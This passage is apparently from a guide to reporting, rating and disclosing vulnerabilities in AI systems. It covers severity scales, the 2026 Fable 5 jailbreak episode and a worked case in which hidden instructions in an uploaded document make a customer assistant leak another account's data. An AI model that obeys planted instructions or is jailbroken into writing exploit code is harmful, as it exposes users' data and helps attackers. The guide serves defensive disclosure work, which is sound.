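- The vendor grades each report, often by rules it does not publish, and a finder who disagrees can't take the case to anyone else.
- Researchers who refuse to sign have no safe channel, so some will publish on social media.

They propose that finders be free to describe their work in general terms after the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and to tell governments and other affected vendors. They also want an independent body to receive and grade reports, and see FLARE-AI as a first step towards one.

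Both have a stake in this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has had a report go unanswered. The wording of the agreements directly supports their claim that the agreements restrict publication. Their suggestion that vendors ignore reports because a written record might help someone sue them is more speculative, since an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

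Anthropic already accepts reports of one kind of model flaw without an NDA. It opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks of its model Fable 5 after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities. Anyone can submit a report. Finders may tell other affected vendors, and they may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and the channel is too new to show whether openness leads to more reports or to more misuse.

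The disagreement is therefore fairly narrow, because nobody in it wants working weapons prompts made public. A vendor could keep those prompts secret indefinitely and still let the finder say that the safeguard failed, how badly, and how long the repair took. Keeping those facts secret is much harder to justify, because it mostly protects the vendor's reputation.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

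*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* addresses the problem of agreeing on what counts as a defect. Its central idea is to judge each model against a written description of its purpose. It defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. This definition is narrower than the one in FLARE-AI because it depends on what the vendor has written down.

The vendor would publish this description in an extended model card, a document that accompanies a model. The intent section states the system's purpose, with measurable targets where possible, for example that a malware detector wrongly flags no more than one harmless file in a thousand. The scope section lists known problems that the vendor can't or won't resolve within a year. To report a flaw, a finder submits a set of inputs with the outputs the model should not have given. The vendor checks whether the samples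 support the claim, and then whether the behaviour contradicts the card. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine the vendor's confidential data. Software would later rerun the samples to check whether the flaw had returned.

Suppose the invented insurer's card says that its assistant answers questions about exclusions correctly at least 99% of the time. A researcher could show that the card is false by asking 200 typical questions and getting 30 wrong answers. A customer's report of one wrong answer about flood damage would not be enough. But if the researcher asked 10,000 questions and submitted only the worst 200, the insurer could fairly reject her report on statistical grounds, and the panel could check by asking for the insurer's records.

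Unlike a complaint on social media, the scheme would give both sides something definite to argue about. But the vendor writes the card, so a vendor that promises little and lists many known problems would leave finders with little to report. The proposal partly deals with this by including any widespread use of a model in its scope, even one the vendor never intended, but someone has to decide when a use has become widespread. Vendors also have to accept the panel's decisions. When the proposal appeared in 2024, it had not yet been piloted in the real world.

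### Transluce's two tracks

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has a simpler approach that doesn't need the vendor's cooperation. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, divides flaws into two categories.

A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three tests: people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could exploit it to do concrete harm soon, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Ordinary security bugs generally qualify, as do a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless the developer is making a good-faith effort and both agree to wait longer. If the flaw may affect other systems, Transluce may also tell their developers.

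Behavioural flaws include most other problems with what models say and do, such as flattery, deception, hate speech and poor handling of users' mental health. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make one in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. For example, if a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in distress, an embargo could leave users unaware of the danger, while publication would do little to help attackers.

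Under this policy, the insurer's doctored invoice would be a security vulnerability, because a fraudster could use it and the insurer can require a person to approve payments. The wrong answers about flood cover would probably be a behavioural flaw. A researcher might reasonably publish them immediately, since customers who know about the problem can check their policies.

The fixed period determines when an embargo ends, even if no repair is ever complete. The definition is less clear, because a universal jailbreak fails Transluce's third test if, as Google and OpenAI would say, it has no direct fix. Transluce's classification makes sense only if a mitigation counts as a fix.

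The policy also has exceptions. Transluce may permanently withhold details that would mainly help malicious users, especially where nobody can patch the system, as when a model's weights have been released. It may also withhold some attack examples to check later whether a fix works beyond the published ones, just as the insurer's testers use variants in a retest. Where Transluce has signed an NDA to get special access, the agreement may override the policy.

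Transluce may make an exception and give no advance notice to a developer or provider that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. More evaluators may adopt their own disclosure rules, because AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy and follow it.

### Differences of kind and of degree

A difference of degree is one that established practice can handle with more effort. A difference of kind requires a different rule.

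| What the bargain needs | Software bug | Model flaw | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed defect | The software breaks a security rule | The same if data or money crosses a boundary; otherwise people may disagree about what the model should do | Kind, for disputed behaviour only |
| One owner | Usually one vendor, sometimes many | Often several vendors, plus integrators and deployers | Degree |
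| Reproduction | Usually reliable | A success rate on a particular version | Degree |
| A patch | Usually removes the flaw | Usually lowers a rate | Degree, but large |
| Control over old copies | Users have a reason to update | An attacker can keep the weaker model | Kind, for released weights |
| Safe publication | Normally safe after the patch | Some outputs stay dangerous | Kind, for a small group of flaws |
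| An identifier | Usually a CVE number | Seldom one | Degree |

Most of the differences of degree have precedents in software. Some ordinary bugs appear only occasionally, so engineers record the conditions and make more attempts to reproduce them. Some flaws also affect many vendors, and Spring and colleagues give the example of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A flaw in the protocol itself affects every product that uses it. If there is no secure way to use a protocol, the flaw gets a single number under the CVE rules, which makes clear that the protocol's designers have to repair it. A jailbreak that works on several models has no equivalent designer, so someone else has to coordinate the vendors, which is work the CERT Coordination Center already does.

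The gap in identifiers is the easiest problem to fix, because the 2020 rules already required the identifier programme to accept whatever a product's owner called a vulnerability. Partial repairs are the hardest problem. Software companies also use mitigations, but mostly while they wait for a patch. Prompt injection and jailbreaks may never be fully fixed, so the embargo needs an end date from the start.

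Someone who wants forbidden answers from a model with released weights has every reason to keep the version that gives them. By contrast, a company with an unpatched web server has a reason to install the patch, because it is the likely victim of an attack. A disclosure deadline pressing the vendor to act can't protect anyone from copies of a model the vendor no longer controls. The finder also has to weigh the harm of publishing the method against the benefit of warning people about the model.

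Disputes about behaviour are different because more testing won't settle them. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct the grammar of abusive messages. But someone has to decide whether an AI assistant should refuse to help with the same messages before anyone can call its behaviour a flaw.

Most reports that reach a deployer will concern boundaries it controls, such as those around customer data and payments. The insurer can handle these under its ordinary disclosure policy, provided it asks the finder which version they tested and how many attempts they made, and agrees a publication date that doesn't depend on a perfect fix. It needs separate rules for reports that contain dangerous material and for complaints about what the assistant says when nobody has crossed a boundary.

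## Rating the severity of an AI vulnerability

A severity rating determines which vulnerability the engineers repair first, how long they have to fix it, and who hears about it. The fictional insurer uses four levels.

| Level | Deadline for a restriction | Deadline for the repair | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Same day | One week | Chief operating officer, head of security, system owner, lawyer |
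| High | Two days | Five weeks | Head of security, system owner |
| Medium | At the owner's discretion | End of next quarter | System owner |
| Low | None | Next planned change | Readers of the quarterly report |

These levels describe what an attacker could do. Incidents have separate levels, which depend on the harm that has already occurred.

In the autumn finding on call summaries, a caller's false statements led the claims agent to approve payments. The finding has a provisional rating of High, and the insurer consults the published scales to decide the final rating.

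### Where CVSS fits poorly

The usual scale for software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. The base score combines how hard the attack is with its effect on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. The score works reasonably well for a flaw like EchoLeak, which could let an outsider steal a company's data.

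CVSS works badly for jailbreaks. If someone gets a chatbot to write malware, the chatbot's data stays private and its service keeps running, so the base score would be low however much damage the malware did elsewhere. CVSS also has no field for a measured success rate, so an attack that works 15% of the time, like the one on the claims agent, can get the same score as one that always works.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that, even for ordinary software, a CVSS base score ignores whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability, whether attackers can reach it, and what the business stands to lose. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses SSVC, a decision framework that takes more of this context into account. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days,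 but it scores only vulnerabilities with a CVE number, which few model flaws have.

### Microsoft's classification

Microsoft's security response centre uses a separate severity classification for AI systems as a guideline when it sorts reports. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the rating drops to Important. The same two levels apply to input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input so that the model gets the answer wrong.

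Other attacks extract information by querying the model. Their rating depends on how sensitive the information is.

| What the attacker obtains | Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working copy of the model | Critical | Important | Low |
| Training records, or sensitive facts about them | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Other users' inputs | Important | Low | Low |
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |

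These ratings apply only if the attacker can be reasonably confident that the information is correct. Microsoft handles leaks with other causes, such as badly configured storage, under its ordinary classification. The insurer's June report would fall under that classification, because a faulty access rule caused the leak. Microsoft does not count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability.

Microsoft assesses harmful content separately and gives it no severity rating. It decides only whether a report is in scope, considering how detailed the model's answer was and whether the information was already available. The categories include weapons information that is not readily available to the public, encouragement of self-harm, and content that makes a crime much easier. Omitting a rating avoids false precision, but a company that adopts the classification must still decide how urgent a jailbreak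 is.

### OWASP's scoring system

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is closer to CVSS. It produces a number from factors such as exploitability, and has an online calculator. OWASP is starting with the main risks of agents, but the system is also meant to cover problems such as data poisoning.

Resilient Cyber, written by a founding member of the project, reports that the system is at version 0.8 and already incorporates SSVC's decision trees. Since the system is unfinished, the insurer could score a few old findings with it before using it to set deadlines.

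### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a disagreement about the severity of one jailbreak took a widely used model offline for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

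Researchers at Amazon, a partner and investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury secretary about the problem, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026). White House officials asked the National Security Agency to help review it, and the agency said it believed someone could remove the model's guardrails.

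On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the models anywhere. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

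David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that the company had not taken the request seriously enough.

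Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall models over such findings, new releases would essentially stop.

**Amazon's account.** Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it doesn't disclose those discussions.

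Several outside experts agreed with Anthropic about the severity. Anthropic had shown Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the government's order misguided and argued that any attempt to fix the behaviour would only make the model less useful to defenders. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

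Anthropic later reported that many less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It described what the jailbreak had unblocked as routine defensive work. That description is a little generous, because Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block, though security teams do often write such demonstrations to understand and repair a flaw.

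The NSA and Anthropic were partly answering different questions, so both could have been right. The NSA's reply addressed whether someone could remove the guardrails, while Anthropic tested whether removing them this way gave an attacker anything new. But Fortune (2026) reported that officials also maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities. The published evidence on that point favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic's own tests. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) quotes a US official saying that the government ran tests too.

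On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. By then Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, the kind of drawback Moussouris had predicted.

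### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

After the episode, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in July 2026. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores for four factors.

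| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with available tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
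| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, and ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. The score for capability gain falls if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful parts.

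The rater adds the four scores to get an initial level. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the rater stops there. Otherwise, the rater can raise the initial level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and other unfixed flaws that combine with this one to make each of them worse.

Capability gain depends on the tools available on the day of the rating, so the same model behaviour can be rated differently at different times. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to discover Log4Shell when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal and the rating would have been more severe. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the rating is CJS-0, because every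 scanner detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing.

A CJS rating therefore needs a date, and old ratings need revisiting. Because the baseline moves, the same jailbreak gets a lower rating as companies release more capable models, even if attackers as a whole have become more dangerous. This is reasonable for deciding whether to fix one model, since a fix achieves little if attackers can switch to another, but it would be a poor way to measure whether AI is making hacking easier.

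### Would a shared scale have prevented the order?

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers nothing new and would rate CJS-0. Officials would probably have disputed that rating, but the argument would then have been about whether other available models could do the same, which both sides could have tested.

The draft would not have resolved every disagreement. Moussouris thought the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed and saw this as a reason to leave it alone, whereas under the draft the lack of a quick fix is a possible reason to raise the rating. A scale also can't make two parties trust each other, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the hasty order partly to personality differences.

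Anthropic's new channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 runs on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. The company's earlier model-safety bounty sought universal jailbreaks, so a narrow technique like Amazon's would not have qualified. Anthropic says it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class.

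### Criticisms of the scales

Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer a body such as OWASP to run it. The author has a role in AIVSS, which gives him an interest in that outcome. Anthropic can reply that it published the criteria, invited criticism and included other companies. Its rule against lowering a rating also limits a vendor's discretion, but a vendor can still end the rating before the other axes count by scoring capability gain at zero.

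Independent testing would deal with this more directly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government's NSA and Center for AI Standards and Innovation reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it themselves.

The CJS scale also covers only hacking, so it can't rate a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon. This narrow scope is defensible because "beyond existing tools" has a definite meaning in hacking, where raters can compare a model with scanners and other models. Some alternatives are broader. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 and includes a test for anthrax-related content. CNAS proposes rating jailbreaks on how many requests and subjects they work for, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how many people can obtain them, and whether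 they still work in long conversations or in agents.

The CJS draft has no separate axis for that last question, which CNAS calls depth. Depth matters because an agent can act on a harmful request as well as answer it. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, but needed days to extend it to agents.

Resilient Cyber's other main criticism is that the CJS scores ignore where a company uses the model. A jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems. A vendor can't know the details of every deployment, so each deployer has to adjust the rating itself. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most companies never did this with CVSS.

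### Three findings on two scales

The insurer rates three findings on Microsoft's classification and the CJS draft, then sets its own level.

| Finding | Microsoft | CJS | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caller's false statements lead the claims agent to approve a payment | Critical | Outside the scale | High |
| A publicly posted prompt gets the customer assistant to help with many kinds of hacking | In scope, no severity | CJS-4 | High |
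| A letter reveals part of the claims agent's system prompt | Not a vulnerability | Outside the scale | Low |

The call-summary finding fits Microsoft's top level because the attacker misuses the agent's authority to pay and no employee has to click anything. That level applies whether the false statements count as prompt injection or input perturbation. The CJS scale does not apply, because the attacker gets money and no help with hacking. The insurer keeps its rating at High because the largest payment was £180 and a person can approve the affected payments until the fix is ready. If fraudsters started using the method, the insurer would raise the rating to Critical.

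The CJS-4 rating for the hacking prompt follows one of Anthropic's examples, which *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes as a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. The insurer's rating assumes that the underlying model is more capable than the tools attackers already have. If it isn't, the rating is CJS-0. Under Microsoft's classification, the finding is a content issue, so it has no severity level however capable the model is.

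The insurer loses no money or customer data through the hacking prompt, but its assistant could help people attack others. The insurer limits the assistant to insurance questions within two days. It tells the model vendor immediately, because only the vendor can retrain the model.

The scales give the leaked system prompt the same rating, and the insurer mostly agrees with it because its payment controls don't depend on keeping the approval rules secret. If the prompt contained a password, the insurer would rate the finding Critical and change the password the same day.

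## Receiving, routing and publishing vulnerability reports

The invented insurer uses a public disclosure policy to tell outsiders where to report flaws, how far they may test them and when they may publish them. It links to the policy from its website, the customer assistant's help page and security.txt, the standard website file for vulnerability reporting instructions.

### The disclosure policy

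| Clause | The insurer's terms |
|---|---|
| Systems in scope | The website, the app, the customer assistant and the claims agent; the insurer forwards reports about suppliers' systems |
| AI issues accepted | Anything that exposes data, moves money or changes records; jailbreaks; repeated wrong answers about cover |
| Permitted testing | Only the finder's own account or a pair of test accounts; up to 200 messages a day; no real claims; stop on seeing anyone else's data |
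| Safe harbour | No legal or account action against people who test in good faith within these rules |
| Response times | Acknowledgement in three working days, a decision in 15, an update every two weeks |
| Sharing | Technical details may go to suppliers and coordinators; the finder's name goes only with consent |
| Publication | Allowed 60 days after the report, even without a repair, but without personal data or attack text that still works |

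Many software policies forbid repeated automated requests because they can slow a service down. A finder who obeyed such a rule couldn't measure how often an attack on an AI system works, so the insurer sets a daily limit on requests instead.

The insurer takes all AI issues through one form, whereas model vendors often split them. In December 2025, Anthropic excluded adversarial testing of its models from its security channel and directed reports of jailbreaks to a separate email address. OpenAI also has separate channels for AI safety issues. Separate channels may suit a vendor with separate security and safety teams, but Longpre and colleagues found that having two or three addresses confuses people reporting problems. The insurer's finders would have even more trouble choosing an address, because they can't see whether a bad answer comes from the system prompt, a retrieved document or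 the model. With a single form, the insurer's staff can sort the reports instead.

The insurer can accept a report without paying for it, and in the first year the insurer offers only public credit. This also avoids the dispute over whether jailbreaks belong in a bug bounty.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and then sends updates when there is noteworthy news. The insurer sends an update every two weeks, which takes a few minutes each time and lets the finder tell a slow repair from a report that nobody has read.

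### Safe harbour and the law

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, so written permission is valuable to a researcher. But the insurer can only give permission for its own systems and make promises about its own conduct. It can't bind a prosecutor, or a model vendor whose terms forbid jailbreaking. The disclosure policy should state these limits, and the insurer's lawyer should check the vendor's contract before the insurer invites outsiders to attack the assistant.

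A company's safe harbour can cover research that its bug bounty doesn't pay for. In July 2024, OpenAI excluded model issues from its bug bounty but still promised safe harbour to people who researched them in line with its policy. The insurer also extends safe harbour to researchers whose reports turn out to be out of scope, because they may not know until afterwards which part of the system was at fault.

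New AI laws add little protection for security researchers, at least in the US. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten bills, four of them now law, from seven states. None creates an offence for security researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for authorised, good-faith research that uses an advanced model. Connecticut's law comes closest because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, which excludes authorised tests.

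Disclose.io's main concern is that the bills could have an indirect effect, because a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers one more reason to make their models refuse a tester's requests. It presents this as an inference and acknowledges that AI companies already refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

### The intake form

A report about ordinary software usually needs to identify the product, the steps to reproduce the problem and its effect. The insurer's form has these additional fields.

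| Field | Why the insurer needs it |
|---|---|
| Model and version, or "unknown" | An attack may fail on another version |
| Access route, such as the website, the app or email | Each route can have its own prompt, filters and tools |
| Settings, such as language or mode | They can change the model's behaviour |
| Time and conversation reference | Staff can look up the exact version and inputs |
| Number of attempts and successes | It shows how many attempts a fair check needs |
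| Complete inputs and outputs, without personal data | Small changes in wording can change the result |
| Expected behaviour | It helps to separate a flaw from a difference of opinion |
| Other systems affected, who else knows, and any publication | It shows whom to warn and how urgently |

Customers usually can't see which model runs the assistant, so the conversation reference is more useful than the version field. Longpre and colleagues report that companies and coordinators consider it critical to know whether a flaw is already public. Of the forms they studied, only Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's (CERT/CC's) collected that information.

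Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even if the images are synthetic and a researcher keeps them only as evidence that a model produced them. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the study gave guidance on this. Child safety organisations recommended sending the evidence to a specialist body, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US. The company would receive a separate report that names the model and the type of problem but contains none of the material.

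The insurer's form therefore shows a warning before the upload field and another before submission. If illegal material arrives anyway, staff must not copy or forward it, and they call the company's lawyer immediately. Nobody tries to reproduce the flaw, because succeeding would create more of the material.

### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI because anyone who finds a flaw affecting several companies has to fill in a different form for each. Their June 2026 paper compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had seven fields, and the longest, MITRE's, had 53. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations.

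The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted short forms, while recipients wanted more detail. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows only those relevant to the type of report.

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

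The first two answers sort the report into one of four types: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. For example, the assistant's wrong answers about flood cover would be a hazard until a customer lost money by relying on them. If the third answer is yes, the form blocks the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities.

At the end, the finder can download the report in a format that other organisations' software can read. FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy. The finder can also have FLARE-AI send the report to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the finder's answers, so if the report names a model, the suggestions include the model's developer.

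One of these routes leads to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC already uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists there review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also issue a CVE number and publish a note. This could help the insurer, which doesn't know which other companies use the same components.

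No published evidence yet shows that FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. They had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws the researchers had already found, and the designers corrected the confusing terms and missing options that came up. This suggests that people can use the form, but not that companies will act on the reports. If FLARE-AI makes it much easier to send a report to ten recipients, each recipient will also have more reports to read.

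The insurer keeps its own form because a general one can't include a field for the assistant's conversation reference, but it also accepts FLARE-AI reports. Accepting them takes little effort and saves some finders from filling in another form.

### From acknowledgement to publication

The head of security owns the process, which has seven steps:

1. Send an acknowledgement with a reference number and the name of a contact.
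2. Search the logs for signs that anyone has already used the flaw. If someone has, start the incident response.
3. Reproduce the flaw on the version the finder used.
4. Rate its severity and restrict the system if necessary.
5. Send each part of the report to whoever can repair it.
6. Repair and retest under the same rules as for the insurer's own findings.
7. Agree the credit and the text with the finder, then publish.

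The third step takes more attempts than it does with ordinary software. Suppose a finder reports 3 successes in 20 attempts. The true success rate could be from 5% to 36%, and finders may stop counting after a lucky run, so the insurer plans for the lower figure. At 5%, the insurer's own 20 attempts would all fail more than a third of the time. It needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If all 59 fail, the insurer tells the finder how many attempts it made and asks for more detail before closing the report.

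The insurer can't put that much effort into every report, because AI has made reports very easy to write. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says duplicate reports are at 15 times their 2023 level and the average report is three times as long. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source projects, though it still accepts reports about their supply chains. According to Root.cz's *Google zastavil program odměn za nalezení chyb v open-source projektech*, Google said the overwhelming majority of the automated reports were invalid.

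Anthropic tells finders to validate every vulnerability and supply a working demonstration, and it may close AI-written reports that are false or theoretical. The insurer also judges reports by their evidence. A ban on AI-written reports would also exclude valid findings from people who used AI to help write them up.

The insurer can first use the conversation reference to look for the alleged answer in the logs. If the logs show that the assistant never produced it, the report is wrong. If 60 reports arrive in a month and a full assessment takes two hours, assessing them all would take 120 hours. If a ten-minute log check of each report rules out 45, the total falls to 40 hours, including the checks.

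Duplicate reports are harder to recognise when the attack is written in ordinary language. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Many of the reports a deployer receives could therefore describe attacks that exploit the same weakness with different words. Security researchers advised FLARE-AI's designers to compare reports by meaning, because software that looks for identical text would miss these duplicates. The insurer groups such reports under one finding and credits the first finder. It also records how many people found the flaw independently, since an attacker is more likely to find a flaw that several people have already found.

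Google will automatically publish reports that are submitted from December 2026 onward and earn $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix before publishing. Finders can remain anonymous and propose edits. The insurer offers its finders the same choices.

### One report with three owners

In January, a researcher opens both of the insurer's test accounts and uploads a document with hidden instructions to one of them. The customer assistant then reveals details from the other account in 12 of 80 attempts, and she attributes this to the model in her report.

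The engineers change one part of the system at a time and find three causes. The system prompt has the assistant follow any guidance in a customer's documents. The retrieval software, an open-source program that finds relevant passages for the model, sometimes fails to apply the filter that should limit its search to one customer. The vendor's model follows some hidden instructions even after the engineers correct the system prompt.

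The insurer rates the finding Critical because an outsider can read a customer's data without the customer doing anything. Critical findings require a restriction on the same day and a repair within a week, so the insurer immediately switches off the assistant's document search.

| | System prompt | Retrieval software | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who repairs it | The insurer's engineers | Volunteer maintainers | The model vendor |
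| First step | Rewrite the prompt on day 1 | Report the faulty filter privately on day 2 | Send the test conversations on day 2 |
| Repair | Live on day 6 | Patch released on day 24, installed on day 25 | New version on day 75 obeys hidden instructions less often |
| If nobody replies | Not applicable | Ask CERT/CC for help on day 17 | Ask CERT/CC for help, and consider another model |
| Publication | Day 60 | Day 24, with a CVE number | General description on day 60; attack text withheld until the new version |

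The maintainers are volunteers who can't meet the insurer's one-week deadline, and the insurer has no right to expect them to. The insurer's engineers instead move each customer's documents into a separate store, so a search can't return another customer's documents even if the filter fails. The fix passes the retest on day 6, and the insurer turns document search back on.

Before forwarding anything, the insurer asks the researcher whether she wants to report the other two flaws herself. She lets the insurer report them but wants credit for both. The insurer sends the maintainers a small example of the faulty filter, with nothing about the insurer's prompt or customers. It sends the vendor the full conversations, the model version, and the numbers of attempts and successes.

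The insurer doesn't announce its own repair on day 6, because even a vague description could lead attackers to the filter while other companies are still using the faulty version. By day 60 the maintainers' patch has been available for five weeks, but the model is still vulnerable. The researcher publishes her account without the text of the hidden instructions. If the insurer had insisted on all three repairs first, she would have had to wait until day 75, or indefinitely if the vendor had done nothing.

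### Shorter deadlines for software flaws

The maintainers in this example took 22 days. Finders have traditionally allowed about 90, but some of the most prolific are shortening that period.

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will aim to publish a flaw after 30 days if it is high or critical in severity and after 45 days otherwise. These new periods apply to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If maintainers don't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch is available, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details. The deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting remains seven days.

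Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) notes that Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the shorter deadline generally covers only the reports Anthropic sends, so it doesn't set a waiting period for researchers who report a flaw in Claude.

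Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, is shortening its wait before publishing a flaw's details in stages. Under its *90+30 policy*, vendors had 90 days to release a patch, and users then had 30 days to install it before the team published the details. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) describes the replacement, in which the team publishes a fixed number of days after its report. The wait is now 90 days, and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028.

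The time users have to install a patch before Project Zero publishes the details depends on when the vendor releases the patch, as the table shows.

| Patch released | Old rule | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 30 days | 70 days | 40 days | 10 days |
| Day 47 | 30 days | 43 days | 13 days | None; details come out 17 days before the patch |
| Day 83 | 30 days | 7 days | None; details come out 23 days before the patch | None; details come out 53 days before the patch |

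Users of software from a fast vendor now get more time before publication than they used to, unless the vendor asks for an earlier date. Most of that extra time goes away in 2028.

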